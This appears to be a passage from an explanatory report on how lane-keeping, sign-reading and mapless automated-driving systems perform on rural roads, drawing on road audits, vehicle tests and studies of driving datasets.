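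The institute has proposed a further study of trips to medical appointments, which are often far from home now that rural areas have lost medical centres. Ahmad says the aim is to help the people who provide transport rather than replace them. That is consistent with his results, but it limits the benefit, because a shuttle that still needs a trained driver costs at least as much to staff as an ordinary minibus.

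## Surveys of whether cars can read rural lines and signs

Worn or missing paint matters far more to ordinary cars, whose lane keeping relies on a camera, than it did to the map-guided vehicles in Iowa and Ohio. In the United States, 86.3% of 2023-model vehicles had lane keeping, and the EU has required it in all new vehicles since July 2024, according to *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Road agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Minnesota have surveyed their roads for places where these cameras would fail, and university teams in Spain and Florida have recorded where production cars lose the lane.

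### From paint to steering

A lane camera sits behind the windscreen and photographs the road many times a second. Software then searches each picture for contrast and marks points where the brightness jumps from one pixel to the next, as it does where grey asphalt meets white paint. Newer systems use a neural network to label the pixels belonging to a line, but it also needs the paint to look different from the road. Engineers often recommend a daytime contrast of about three to one between line and road.

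The software then fits a smooth curve through the points. A common form is

y = c₀ + c₁x + ½c₂x²,

where x is the distance ahead of the car and y is the distance from the car's axis to the line, measured sideways. The first term is how far away the line is now, the second is the angle between the car and the line, and c₂ is the curvature, which equals one divided by the radius of the bend. The software rejects fits that no road could have, such as zigzags or lines that cross.

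With a curve for each side of the lane, the software can work out where the middle is. Count distances to the left as negative. If the left line is 1.7 m away and the right line 1.9 m, the middle of the lane is at

(−1.7 + 1.9) ÷ 2 = 0.1 m,

or 10 cm to the right of the car. The steering motor turns the wheel to close that gap and follow the curvature, within limits on how far and how fast it may turn.

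An error in one line therefore moves the target by half as much. If the software detects a strip of crack sealant 0.6 m inside the left line instead of the line, the car will aim 0.3 m too far right. A missing centre line can move the target much further. On a road with two 3 m lanes, a car in the middle of its own lane is 1.5 m from the near edge line and 4.5 m from the far one. If the camera detects only those two lines, the target is (−4.5 + 1.5) ÷ 2 = −1.5 m, which is the middle of the road.

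### Wear, water, shadow and sealant

Worn lane markings leave fewer points in the image for software to fit a curve to, but short gaps do little harm because the curve bridges them. In iMOVE Australia's *Road Infrastructure Readiness Study* (2020), open-source software handled short missing sections and poorly defined paint but had trouble getting through intersections, where the lines stop.

Pale concrete has a similar effect even when the paint is new. Wang and colleagues describe a car that drifted on a white road with white lines, first 0.4 m to the right and then 0.8 m to the left. The second drift took it almost out of its lane as a large truck passed on that side, and the driver took over. Spray and snow hide the lines, and low sun can overexpose the camera image until paint and road look equally white.

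Shadow shortens the stretch of line that the software can follow. In one picture from a Minnesota survey, the software could follow the centre line for only 10 to 20 feet before it disappeared into deep shade. A car at 55 mph covers 20 feet, or 6 m, in a quarter of a second. That length is also too short to show a bend. On a curve of 200 m radius, a line departs from straight by 9 cm after 6 m, which is less than the width of the paint, and by 4 m after 40 m (x²/2R, where x is the distance and R the radius).

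Sealant, tyre marks and the scars of old paint add detected points where there is no lane line. Wet or shiny sealant can stand out more than the paint next to it.

Darkness does little harm to line detection. On iMOVE Australia's drive, the software detected lines correctly 85% of the time at night and 75% by day, probably because headlights make reflective paint stand out against a dark road and there is less visual clutter. Reddy (2020) drove two vehicles about 600 km in the Netherlands and rated their performance high in darkness or rain alone, lower when it was both dark and raining, and lowest in rain under streetlights. Few country roads have streetlights, so lane keeping may work best on them at night, when drivers have the most trouble seeing, provided that the road has lines.

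A car's response to losing a line depends on its make. Wang and colleagues report that a Hyundai Ioniq 5 moved 0.4 m to the left where another lane merged, then disengaged, while a Ford Mustang Mach-E stayed centred where its lane divided. They suspect that Ford's software follows whichever line is not changing. One comparison at two different places cannot confirm that, but it shows why a survey of the paint alone cannot predict how every car will behave.

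### The Austroads audit

Austroads, the association of Australian and New Zealand road agencies, commissioned the largest of these surveys. *Are we there yet?*, a presentation by programme manager Wall, gives the totals as 25,106 km of road, 8,442,006 line segments and 8,354 signs. Austroads' *Infrastructure Changes to Support Automated Vehicles on Rural and Metropolitan Highways* (2019) puts the sample at under 2% of the network, but 25,106 km is nearly 3% of the 900,000 km that Wall says the members manage.

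The Australian Road Research Board (ARRB) carried out the audit and explains its method in *Roads that cars can read* (2019). ARRB staff assessed the same kinds of road in three ways: they rated lines and signs by eye from survey video, processed recorded video with software, and, on some roads, drove with a real-time vision system similar to those in production cars. The third method matters because a worn line does not necessarily stop a production car's system from working. These systems average over long distances, so a patch of gravel over the paint may have no effect.

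The board concluded that most highways and freeways could support lane keeping if they had good lines, plenty of traffic and mobile coverage. Signs in the correct position were easy to read. The main weakness was missing lines. Lane positioning needs a line on both sides, and Austroads reports that "significant proportions of the road network" had no edge lines.

For fully automated driving the outlook was worse. Roadworks, temporary lanes and missing lines were common, and in 2019 no company could supply a detailed map of either country. The audit took place in good conditions, away from intersections and towns. It covered only freeways and highways, so it provides little evidence about the minor roads where lines are scarcest.

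The results depended heavily on the software used. In Queensland's 4,854 km audit, the video-processing software classed 86% of lines as low contrast, but people viewing the images rated more of them as medium. iMOVE Australia reports that the same software found only 49% of speed signs. The production-type system, tested on a smaller sample of roads, found 99% of the signs that human surveyors had found. An agency that relied on the weaker software would have replaced thousands of signs that cars could already read.

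iMOVE Australia's own study broke its results down by road type. A research car with cameras, lidar and corrected satellite positioning covered 1,200 km of urban and rural road. On fairly straight sections, the software detected lines correctly 85% of the time on highways and 70% on both arterials and other roads. Because this was open-source software, the gap between road types is more informative than the percentages themselves.

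### Drive MN

Minnesota's transport department asked where its roads would be hard for a lane camera to read. Tillman, Weber and Hudson (2022), in *Drive MN Final Report*, describe how two research vehicles covered 1,086 miles in all eight of the department's districts over four days that August. People did all the driving because the onboard computers could not record the data and run the automation at the same time. Recording also let the team replay a difficult stretch as often as it liked.

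The team ran video from two cameras on one Ford Fusion through two open-source lane detection programs, which gave four readings of every stretch of road. One program was Apollo's, from the same software family that drove the vehicles in Iowa and Ohio. Engineers then compared the computed lines with the paint and annotated more than 300 places, including some where detection worked well. They describe eight categories of problem but list seven.

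| Category | What happened |
|---|---|
| Freeway ramps and turn lanes | With no line across the opening, the computed edge of the lane ran off into the turn lane |
| Poor lane lines | With the centre line worn away, the software took the far edge of the road as the edge of the lane |
| Construction and maintenance | Crack sealant, tyre marks and scars of old lines looked like lane lines |
| Poor contrast | The software missed pale paint on pale concrete |
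| Tight curves | The software could not fit a line to the bend |
| Environment | Fog, glare and blocks of sun and shade hid the lines |
| Dynamic lanes | Two sets of lines led to two roads, and only overhead signals and barriers showed which was open |

The centre-line failure, in which the car steers for the middle of the road as in the example above, is the most serious for rural roads. Tillman and colleagues include a photograph of a two-way road where chipped paint and pavement repairs caused this failure. Fresh paint on another road let the software identify both sides of the lane.

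It is harder to say how common such places are, because the counts cover only places the engineers chose to annotate, and the team warns against reading them as frequencies. The route was also mostly on trunk highways, the state's main roads, with a planned maximum of 10% to 20% on other roads. Local roads are likely to have fewer painted lines, so the results may not represent them as the team hoped. Neither of the two programs was used in any production car.

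### Reading the speed limit

A sign camera must find the sign, read it and determine whether it applies to the car. It can fail at each stage, and some roads have no signs to read.

Many rural roads have no speed limit signs for long stretches because a general limit applies to that class of road, which drivers are supposed to know. A car has to get the limit from a map or carry over the last sign it passed, which may have been for a village several miles back.

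The Austroads audit found that 7% of speed signs in Queensland were obscured and 6% were in poor condition. In most other jurisdictions, fewer than 1% were in poor condition.

The camera may also misread a sign in plain view. Electronic signs are the hardest to read because their lamps flash too fast for people to notice, and a camera's short exposure can catch a number half lit. The toll-road company Transurban drove seven commercial cars over 5,500 km of motorway in south-east Queensland. iMOVE Australia reports that the cars misread or failed to read electronic speed signs 65% of the time in the open and 95% of the time in tunnels. Austroads returned to the problem in *Recommended changes to physical infrastructure practices* (2023), which includes advice on electronic signs.

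Software can also detect signs that do not exist. The results of iMOVE Australia's 1,200 km drive show how often this happened.

| Road type | Signs | Correct | False or wrongly classified, as a share of signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 4,648 | 20% | 165% |
| Rural | 3,878 | 35% | 175% |
| Arterial | 13,960 | 45% | 120% |
| Collector | 15,766 | 40% | 120% |

On rural roads the software, again open source, made five wrong detections for every right one. The 99% from the production-type system shows that a commercial product could do much better even in 2019, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the 99% covers speed signs on major roads, while the table includes give-way signs, pedestrian crossings and speed humps on roads of every kind.

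A car can read a sign correctly and still get the wrong speed limit if the sign belongs to another road. A 50 km/h sign on a slip road or a parallel farm track may face the camera as directly as one on the main road. Austroads included an adjacent sign among its test cases for this reason.

A map prevents many of these mistakes. When iMOVE Australia's researchers gave the software a map of where the signs were, its accuracy rose from about 45% to 96%, although they tried this on only 255 signs. But maps contain errors too. The crews in Ohio found some, and Transurban's cars sometimes had the wrong speed limit stored.

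These errors now affect ordinary drivers, because the EU regulation that made lane keeping compulsory also requires intelligent speed assistance. This warns drivers who exceed the limit or gently restrains the car, and drivers can override it. Carmakers may use a camera, a map or both to find the limit. When the two disagree, neither should automatically take priority. The camera is the better source if the council changed the limit last month, and the map is better if the camera read a sign on the slip road. A car that always set its cruising speed by the lower limit could slow to 50 km/h on a 90 km/h road with a lorry behind it. When the system only warns, mistakes are just annoying at first, but they matter more once the driver starts to ignore it.

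### Where lane keeping stops in bends

Good paint does not guarantee that the car can follow it. A car going round a bend needs a sideways acceleration equal to its speed squared divided by the radius. At 90 km/h, which is 25 metres a second, a bend of 200 m radius needs

25² ÷ 200 ≈ 3.1 m/s².

UN Regulation 79, the international rule on steering equipment, lets carmakers choose how much sideways acceleration their lane keeping will produce, up to 3 m/s² for cars. The bend in the example slightly exceeds that limit, so the car would have to slow to 88 km/h. Banking the road reduces the force the tyres must supply, so in theory lane keeping could almost handle this bend without slowing.

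Real cars have done much worse. García, Camacho-Torregrosa and Padovani Baez (2020), in *Examining the effect of road horizontal alignment on the speed*, drove a 2017 BMW 520d through 178 curves around Valencia. They approached each curve at different speeds, first in steps of 10 km/h and then more finely, until they knew to within 2 km/h the fastest speed at which lane keeping stayed on. It took more than ten passes per curve on average. After they removed curves where something else had caused the failure, 132 results remained. For radii up to about 900 m these fit the formula

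v = 16.36 + 0.2299R − 0.0001274R²,

with v in km/h and R in metres. The table applies it to three radii and compares the result with the speed that 3 m/s² would allow on a flat road.

| Radius | Fastest speed with lane keeping | Sideways acceleration at that speed | Speed at 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 57 km/h | 1.3 m/s² | 88 km/h |
| 300 m | 74 km/h | 1.4 m/s² | 108 km/h |
| 450 m | 94 km/h | 1.5 m/s² | 132 km/h |

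The BMW's automated steering stopped working at about half of what the regulation permits, or less. It did not work on curves with a radius under 170 m, even below 50 km/h. On curves with a radius under 450 m, a driver at the 85th percentile of speed went faster than the system could. García and colleagues conclude that the system could not handle most curves on two-lane rural roads at a reasonable speed. The only sign of failure on the dashboard was a symbol that changed from green to orange.

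That car is now nine years old. Wang and colleagues have more recent data from over 200 hours of driving in Florida, starting in summer 2024, and another 80 hours from users of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program. The data cover more than 60 car models. The researchers counted a deviation of 0.25 m from the lane centre as abnormal, and a deviation of 0.65 m or any disengagement as a critical failure. On straight roads with clear lines, the cars stayed within 0.2 m of the centre. In a sharp left-hand bend, the Ioniq 5 ran 1.2 m wide of the centre, more than twice the room a car has to spare on each side of a 3 m lane.

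The Ioniq 5's steering could not turn far or fast enough, and Wang and colleagues attribute this to safety limits on the motor. They derive how quickly its turning force must grow as a bend tightens:

rate of change of force ∝ v³ × (change in curvature per metre of road).

The demand rises with the cube of speed, so going from 80 to 100 km/h nearly doubles it. A bend that tightens suddenly is also harder than a steady one of the same radius. Modern highways have transition sections that make curves begin gradually, which many old country roads lack.

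Human drivers in the same data tended to move towards the inside before a bend, which left them room to drift out. Most lane-keeping systems followed the centre and drifted outwards, though Wang and colleagues note that Tesla's more advanced system already adjusted its path. The average drift was small. The line they fitted to the data implies only about 4 cm of extra drift on a 200 m bend, so the 1.2 m case was an exception. In a separate statistical model, the risk of deviation rose markedly above a curvature of 0.006 per metre, a radius of 167 m. This is close to the BMW's cut-off of 170 m, although the tests were seven years apart, but the BMW's cut-off is where the system stopped working rather than where the risk rose.

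The best evidence on whole rural roads comes from *A Bayesian approach to planning support on two-lane rural roads* (2026), by López, Moll and colleagues. They drove a 2018 Audi Q2 and a 2022 Volkswagen Tiguan along three two-lane roads near Valencia, totaling 159 km counting both directions, and recorded the share of each stretch driven with partial automation on. The lane markings were generally good, and the researchers excluded disengagements that seemed to be caused by the markings.

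The curvature of each stretch was the total angle of its bends per kilometre, measured in gons. A right angle is 100 gons, so the bends on a road at 400 gons per kilometre add up to a full circle every kilometre. Partial automation worked for more than 90% of the distance on stretches below 100 gons per kilometre, less than half on those above 250, and less than a quarter on those above 400, where the likely range was 13% to 37%.

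López and colleagues consider roads in the middle range, between 100 and 250 gons per kilometre, the most dangerous. The system stays on for 60% to 90% of the way on these roads, which they argue is long enough for a driver to trust it and stop expecting it to fail. On the most winding roads it fails so often that nobody would rely on it. They infer this from the engagement figures and did not measure drivers' trust or crashes. Some support comes from American motorways, where drivers used automation less as bends tightened. In *Use of Level 1 and 2 driving automation on horizontal curves*, the likelihood of using adaptive cruise control in one model was 71.6% lower on the sharpest curves than on straight road, but those drivers could anticipate the problem.

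The newer Tiguan slowed down for difficult bends, and its system stayed on slightly more on the most winding stretches, but overall the two cars did not differ significantly. Both cars had to travel at 65 km/h or more to keep the system on, so slowing down doesn't help on bends that are too tight for that speed.

### Narrow lanes

Two of the Valencia engineers tested lane width separately in *Influence of Lane Width on Semi-Autonomous Vehicle Performance* (García García and Camacho-Torregrosa, 2020). The driver always had to steer in lanes narrower than 2.5 m, and automatic control was always possible at 2.75 m and above. The engineers estimated a 50% chance of automatic control being possible at 2.72 m, so nearly all the change happens within a few centimetres near the top of the 2.5–2.75 m range.

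Reddy's Dutch results are similar. The rating was high on straight roads and right-hand curves with lanes at least 2.5 m wide, and low on left-hand curves with narrower lanes. The Dutch threshold is slightly lower, but both tests used only one or two vehicles. Edge lines can make this problem worse. On a 5.4 m road with a centre line, they leave two lanes less than 2.7 m wide, where the car tested in Valencia would probably have handed steering back to the driver.

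### How many crashes lane keeping prevents

There is less evidence on crashes than on steering. Wang and colleagues cite research in which lane departure warning, which alerts the driver but does not steer, reduced relevant crashes by 11% to 21%. They also cite a European Commission projection that lane keeping and the other newly compulsory systems will together prevent over 25,000 deaths by 2038, but lane keeping's share cannot be determined from that total.

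Roadway departures account for about 64% of rural road deaths. If every American vehicle had a system that prevented 11% to 21% of those roadway departure deaths, total rural road deaths would fall by 7% to 13%, or roughly 1,100 to 2,100 a year at the 2024 level. This rough estimate assumes that fatal crashes would fall as much as other crashes and that the system would work as well on county roads as elsewhere.

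Both assumptions are doubtful. Automatic steering might do better than a warning because it does not depend on a drowsy driver's reaction. However, many roadway departures happen where the paint is worn or the bend is tight, which is where the tests above found lane keeping weakest. The 61% of rural deaths that happen on straight sections are a more promising target, since a drowsy driver drifting off a straight, well-marked road at night is close to the ideal case for this technology.

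### Repaint the roads or improve the cars

The argument for painting lines first is that they help all drivers, including those whose vehicles have no automation. Edge lines guide cameras, and they also guide human drivers in the dark. Austroads calls them a "no regrets" investment for this reason in its final report, and also recommends better contrast between the lines and the road.

Several improvements require only small changes to road markings. Tillman and colleagues show that a dotted line across the entrance to a turn lane was enough to keep the software in the correct lane. Minnesota's manual allows black paint alongside white on pale concrete, and recommends markings that reflect in the wet where the pavement is expected to last more than three years. Widening lines from 100 to 150 mm also makes them easier to detect.

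Standards have moved slowly. In *Aussie roads face autonomous challenges* (Carsales, 2019), Wall said the main obstacle for road agencies was a lack of clear guidance. American agencies have had some since December 2023, when the eleventh edition of the federal manual on signs and markings was issued with a new Part 5 on automated vehicles. Tillman and colleagues, writing while it was still a draft, wanted Minnesota to use it when revising the state's own manual.

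Road agencies are unlikely to paint lines on every rural road. Gravel roads cannot hold paint, and the United States has about 1.66 million miles of paved rural road. A centre line and two edge lines on all of it would come to about 5 million miles of paint. Every ten cents per foot of line adds about $1,600 per mile of road, or $2.6 billion for the whole paved network, and the paint wears off. Some of that spending would not be new, because many of these roads already have some lines, but a county that struggles to fill potholes will not put edge lines on a road that carries forty cars a day.

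In the Valencia results, the cars' automation disengaged on winding stretches even though the lines were good. Easing those bends would mean rebuilding the road. Posting a lower speed is cheaper and helps human drivers too, but the automation in López and colleagues' cars switched off below 65 km/h. New paint is therefore most useful on fairly straight, reasonably busy roads where lines are the only thing missing, and an agency can find those roads from its existing records of curves and traffic.

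García and colleagues suggest rating each stretch of winding road for how well automation copes with it and telling drivers the result. A sign or dashboard message could warn them before the bends begin, while they still have time to take the wheel. This would remove some of the surprise that López and colleagues worry about, though the road would be no easier for the car.

iMOVE Australia's advice in 2020 was that the amount of roadside work depended on the vehicle. Cars with lidar and a detailed map would need few physical changes, while cars without them would need clearer signs, lines through intersections and better markings at roadworks. It knew of only one manufacturer then taking the second route. It also doubted that such a car could locate itself well enough to drive autonomously.

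## Research on driving without painted lines or a detailed map

Since iMOVE Australia expressed that doubt in 2020, Tesla's system and some commercial trucks have gone into service without detailed maps, and much current research is on how a vehicle can work out the lane for itself. Most of this software is trained on recorded drives, so its performance on a country road depends first on which roads were recorded.

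### What the driving datasets contain

Developers train a neural network to find a road by giving it examples, each a recorded picture paired with the correct answer, such as the position of every lane line. Training adjusts the network until its output comes close to those answers, but does not test it on kinds of road missing from the examples.

*D2HDMap* (2026) describes nuScenes, one of the most widely used public datasets, as 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, or about five and a half hours of driving. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) reports that 74% of the training scenes in NAVSIM, a benchmark for software that plans a car's path, come from Las Vegas and the rest from Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. Older datasets are no more rural. *Vision-Based Perception for Autonomous Vehicles in Off-Road Environment Using Deep Learning* (2025)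 lists several, including Cityscapes, which has 5,000 precisely labelled images of paved city streets, and concludes that most open datasets cover urban areas. Companies have much larger private collections but seldom publish how much of them is rural.

The labels add to the training-data gap. In *MapLightning* (2026), as in most work of this kind, the network is trained to detect road boundaries, lane dividers and pedestrian crossings. A gravel road has no dividers or crossings, and its boundary is a strip where the stones thin out into grass. In a city the boundary is usually a kerb, with a straight edge, a constant height and often a line of shadow. A network that relies on those kerb features can score well in Boston but find no boundary on gravel, or mistake the edge of a wheel rut for one.

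*Road Segmentation for ADAS/AD Applications* (2025) gives a small example of this kind of error. One network was trained on KITTI, a dataset recorded mostly in suburban Karlsruhe, and another on pictures of wide Californian highways with few trees. The KITTI network missed the part of the road in deep tree shadow and classified pavements as road because they were a similar colour. It also had far fewer training images and no earlier training, so the comparison cannot show how much the choice of roads mattered. But tree shade and verges similar in colour to the road are common in the countryside.

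Researchers have started to collect data on rural roads. *Panoptic-CUDAL* (2025) provides labelled lidar scans from rural Australia in the rain, when large puddles form on the road. It reports acceptable performance from networks trained on those scans, which suggests that networks can learn to handle rural roads when the data exist. The 2025 work on off-road vision included a test track built to record unpaved ground in poor visibility.

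The largest recent rural effort comes from the University of Toronto. In *Boreas Road Trip*, Lisus, Papais and colleagues (2026) drove nine routes repeatedly for a total of 643 km. Two of the routes are rural and make up about 174 km, or 27% of the total. They drove a 16.4 km loop through dense forest four times and a 10.8 km loop among farms ten times. On the farm loop, dust clouds and a lack of landmarks caused difficulty.

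Companies also test their vehicles mostly in cities. Kettering University's *Kettering Students' Published Research Identifies Gaps in Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, from October 2026, describes a paper in the journal *AI & Society* by three former students, Olivia Gettel, Chanc Gettel and Charlie Gates, and two of their professors, Diane Peters and James Huggins. They examined 33 American cities where testing had begun or somebody had committed to it by 2019. None was rural by their measure of population density. They later added six cities from 2025, and most of the locations were still urban.

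That result is weaker than it sounds, because a list of cities was unlikely to include many rural places. A trial based in a city can also use the country roads around it, as Iowa's did. The students' count does show where companies chose to base their work. Two of the students grew up in a rural area, where people worried about winter roads and a lack of charging points, and Olivia Gettel says the research showed that many of those concerns were valid. *Självkörande bilar på landet?*, from the Swedish news site Dagens PS, cites a summary of what appears to be the same paper and adds poor lighting and wild animals to these concerns.

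### How far accuracy falls in a new place

Researchers normally test a network on recordings they kept out of its training. With driving data this can be misleading, because recordings from different days may show the same street. *MapLightning* reports that training and test locations overlap by 79.4% in nuScenes and 45.0% in Argoverse 2, both city datasets. A network can therefore score well by memorizing the layout of particular streets. The overlap matters more for detecting lanes than for detecting cars and people, because lanes stay in the same place.

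Training on one dataset and testing on another removes the overlap between training and test data. *GenMapping* (2024) did this with three methods that map lanes from camera images. The score is the area shared by the predicted and true map elements, as a percentage of the total area they cover together.

| Method, trained on nuScenes | Score on nuScenes | Score on Argoverse | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
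| LSS | 31.9 | 1.8 | 6% |
| HDMapNet | 35.3 | 3.7 | 11% |
| GenMapping | 40.4 | 10.1 | 25% |

Training on Argoverse and testing on nuScenes gave similar drops in score. Even GenMapping, which was designed to cope with such a change, lost three-quarters of its score. Part of the drop comes from the cameras, since the two datasets use different numbers of them in different positions. A car that leaves town for the country keeps the same cameras, so it would avoid that part of the drop. But both datasets show city streets with kerbs and paint, and a gravel road differs from a Boston street much more than a street in another city does.

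A more recent test than these 2024 studies used only one dataset, which keeps the cameras the same. *AerialFusionMapNet* (2026), which combines aerial photographs with the car's sensors, sorted the nuScenes test scenes by whether they lay inside the area covered in training. When the network mapped an area 100 m long and 50 m wide around the car, it scored 90.1 out of 100 on scenes inside the training area and 39.3 on scenes outside it. When it mapped 60 m by 30 m, the difference was modest, and the score outside was 54.0.

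The smaller area is of little use at rural speeds. If the car is at its centre, the map reaches 30 m ahead, which a car at 55 mph covers in 1.2 seconds. The larger area gives two seconds. The scores are also more lenient than they look. In the version *D2HDMap* uses, a predicted line counts as correct if it lies within a set distance of the real one, and the final score is the average for distances of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 m. A car in a normal lane has about 0.8 m to spare on each side, so a line that passes the loosest test could still lead it off the road.

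Lisus and colleagues come closest to testing on rural roads. They ran leading methods for tracking a vehicle's position and movement on their nine routes, and many that did well in simple surroundings became much less accurate on the harder routes. The harder routes include a tunnel and a freeway as well as the forest and farm loops, so the drop in accuracy is not specific to rural roads. These methods depend less on training data than lane detection does, but their designers had tuned them to easy roads, which has a similar effect.

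### MapLite

MapLite, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, avoids much of this problem because it detects the shape of the road instead of paint or kerbs. Ort, Paull and Rus introduced the approach in *Autonomous vehicle navigation in rural environments without detailed prior maps* (2018). It combines a coarse public map, such as OpenStreetMap, with data from the vehicle's sensors.

1. The software plans a route on the coarse map, which stores roads as lines that meet at junctions. Ordinary satellite positioning gives the car's rough place on it.
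2. It picks a local goal, which is a point further along the route and within range of the sensors.
3. Lidar measures the ground ahead. A road is usually flatter than the land beside it, so the software can separate the two and estimate where the edges are.
4. The software fits smooth curves to those edges and plans a path to the local goal that obeys the rules for that stretch of road.
5. As the car moves, the software uses its measured motion to shift the edges and path to match, corrects them with each new scan, and sets the next goal.

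This division of work makes large map errors tolerable. If the public map placed a junction 5 m from its true position, a vehicle that steered by the map, as Iowa's shuttle did, would turn into the ditch. MapLite uses the map only to determine that the route goes left at the next junction, and it finds the actual opening with lidar.

The researchers tested a Toyota Prius on unpaved country roads in Devens, Massachusetts. According to MIT's announcement, it reliably detected the road more than 100 feet (30 m) ahead. That range sets a limit on speed. If the car brakes at 4 m/s² on loose stone after a delay of half a second, its stopping distance at speed v is

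0.5v + v² ÷ (2 × 4).

This comes to 30 m (about 100 feet) at about 31 mph. At 55 mph the car would need about 88 m. A vehicle that could detect only 100 feet of road ahead could therefore drive at a sensible speed on gravel, but would be too slow for a paved county road.

MIT also said that MapLite was not yet reliable enough for mountain roads, because it did not allow for large changes in elevation. The assumption about flatness could also fail where a gravel road runs level into a farmyard or where snow has filled the ditches. *MapLite* (2020), by Ort, Murthy and colleagues, describes a later version that matched the shape of the road ahead to the public map, so it did not need satellite positioning. They tested it on more than 15 km of road with over 100 junction crossings. That is a reasonable demonstration for a university, but even if the car made no mistakes at 100 junctions, its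 true failure rate could still be one in 33. Neither paper shows how the car would handle an oncoming lorry on a road one and a half vehicles wide.

### Satellite positioning in Minnesota

In the University of Minnesota tests led by Rajesh Rajamani, the two-antenna receiver was accurate to within 0.1 m under open sky but lost all satellites under dense trees. CCAT reports that the team drove on rural main and side roads, in downtown Minneapolis and on other local streets. On open rural roads, the vehicle also used the receiver's positions to identify and handle junctions.

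The second antenna mainly helps with direction. Software using a single antenna can only infer which way the car points from how its position changes. A second antenna on the roof lets the software calculate the heading from the angle of the line between the two, even when the car is standing still. If the antennas are 1 m apart and the error in their relative position is 1 cm, the heading is wrong by about 0.6 degrees. Doubling the distance between them halves the error.

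How long the car can continue under trees depends on how accurate that heading is. Suppose it loses all satellite signals at 55 mph with its heading wrong by half a degree, and its other sensors keep it on exactly that course. It drifts sideways at 0.21 m a second and uses up its 0.8 m margin in 3.7 seconds, after about 90 m, and many woods are deeper than that.

The team tested low-cost radar as well as the cheaper single-antenna receiver, and the radar performed strongly. Lidar positioning was more reliable with a map made in advance than with one built during the drive. The researchers suggested choosing routes with some open sky, which would help a shuttle service but not a household at the end of a wooded lane. They left junction safety and the loss of satellite signals under trees for future work.

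A vehicle that steers by coordinates doesn't need painted lines, but it still needs a map, and usually a mobile connection to receive the correction signal. *An Ohio University researcher is helping pull self-driving cars out of sci-fi* (Payne, 2026) is an interview with Jay Wilhelm, the Ohio University engineer who worked on the trial near Athens. He doubts that adding mobile masts there is feasible, because a mast that would cover miles of flat country may reach only a couple of hundred yards among the hills of southeast Ohio. He would rather find the vehicle's position with the lidar and cameras it already carries to avoid obstacles.

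The forest loop near Toronto shows that trees make precise positioning difficult even with expensive equipment and no time pressure. Lisus and colleagues calculated their reference positions after each drive by combining satellite data with data from an inertial sensor. Positions from different drives agreed to within about 0.03 m on the farm loop, but only to within 0.40 m in the forest, which is half the spare room on each side of a car in a normal lane.

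### Building a lane map during the drive

Many newer systems use cameras to map the lanes around the car continuously, plan a path on that map, and discard it once the car has moved on. A single image is not enough, because a passing van or glare can briefly hide a line and make the mapped lanes jump. *Online Temporal Fusion for Vectorized Map Construction in Mapless Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by counting lane detections over time.

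Their system runs a neural network on the pictures from all the cameras. The network outputs lane lines, road edges and stop lines as chains of points, each with a confidence value, and the software rejects those with low confidence or an impossible zigzag shape. It then uses the car's measured motion to place the rest in a fixed frame of reference divided into small cubes. Each cube stores how many times the network has detected each type of marking there. Once a cube's highest count passes a threshold, the software treats that marking as real.

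The software must also identify which cubes belong to the same line. For each pair, it counts how often both have appeared in one detection. If that count is high compared with the number of times either has appeared at all, the two probably lie on the same painted line. The software groups them, fits straight segments through each group, and pairs neighbouring boundaries into lanes where the distance between them is plausible. It then links each lane to the ones it leads into, so the planner can use these links to find where the car can go.

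Chen and colleagues tested the system in complicated city traffic, where its maps were much more consistent and accurate than the network's raw output and good enough to drive by. Two of its steps may work less well on a country road. The first is counting detections of a line before treating it as reliable. If the system needed ten detections at ten pictures a second, a car at 55 mph would travel 25 m before a new line became reliable. The second is pairing lines to form lanes, which assumes an ordinary road layout. An unmarked road 5.5 m wide has two edges and no line between them. The software might treat it as one very wide lane centred on the middle of the road, or reject the pair as too far apart and find no lane. Human drivers keep right when they see another vehicle, a traffic rule that cannot be inferred from the markings.

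Other researchers give the network extra information. *ReSMap* (2026) adds satellite photographs to the camera images and scores 82.8 on nuScenes using images from a single moment, or 84.9 when it also uses earlier images. PriorDrive, a competing method, scores 80.5 with a coarse map, an imperfect detailed map and records of earlier drives. These scores come from the original split of nuScenes, which *ReSMap* says may overestimate how well methods work in new places. Satellite photographs are still attractive for rural areas because they already cover roads that no mapping van has visited. But they may be years old, and a tree canopy that blocks satellite signals also hides the road from above.

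### From images straight to a path

End-to-end systems train one network to turn sensor data into a planned path. Some also draw a lane map as a by-product, but engineers don't have to define what a lane is. In principle, this suits unmarked roads well. If the training drives include people keeping to the middle of a gravel road and moving over for a pickup, the network can learn to do the same without being given a rule.

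In an early demonstration on a small country road in Britain, Alex Kendall, co-founder of the company Wayve, let go of the wheel of a car with a few cheap cameras and a large neural network. He took the wheel again for a few seconds each time the car veered off. Heaven reports in *The big new idea for making self-driving cars that can go anywhere* that, by Kendall's account, the car learned to stay on the road in under 20 minutes. Heaven describes this as the first use of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, to teach a car to drive on a road. But the car learned and performed on the same road, so the demonstration could not show that it would manage a different one. The start-ups in Heaven's article believed that relying entirely on learning would produce cars that can go anywhere sooner than mapping every street would.

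Poh and colleagues tested that belief independently on the NAVSIM benchmark, where 89.6% of the test scenes in the standard split lie within 4 m of a training scene. They made a new split that assigned whole districts to either training or testing, trained each planner separately on each split, and compared the results on 7,941 scenes that were in neither split's training data. For 85% of those scenes, the standard training data included another drive past the same place in the same direction. Scores run from 0 to 100, and a plan that takes the car off the road or into a collision can score zero.

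| Planner | Input | Score, standard training | Score, new districts | Scenes scoring zero, standard | Scenes scoring zero, new districts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | Cameras and lidar | 87.5 | 81.4 | 5.4% | 10.6% |
| Latent TransFuser | Cameras | 81.0 | 77.2 | 12.1% | 15.1% |
| DrivoR | Cameras | 93.2 | 89.7 | 2.7% | 5.5% |
| Ego-MLP | The car's own motion only | 64.3 | 62.8 | 28.4% | 30.1% |

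Most of DiffusionDrive's six-point loss came from complete failures, the scenes that scored zero for reasons including collisions and road exits. Their share nearly doubled from 5.4%, which accounts for about 4.7 points of the loss. In the scenes it did not fail, its plans were almost as good as before, averaging 92.5 with standard training and 91.1 with the new districts. If the failure rate had not changed, its overall score would have dropped by only 1.3 points.

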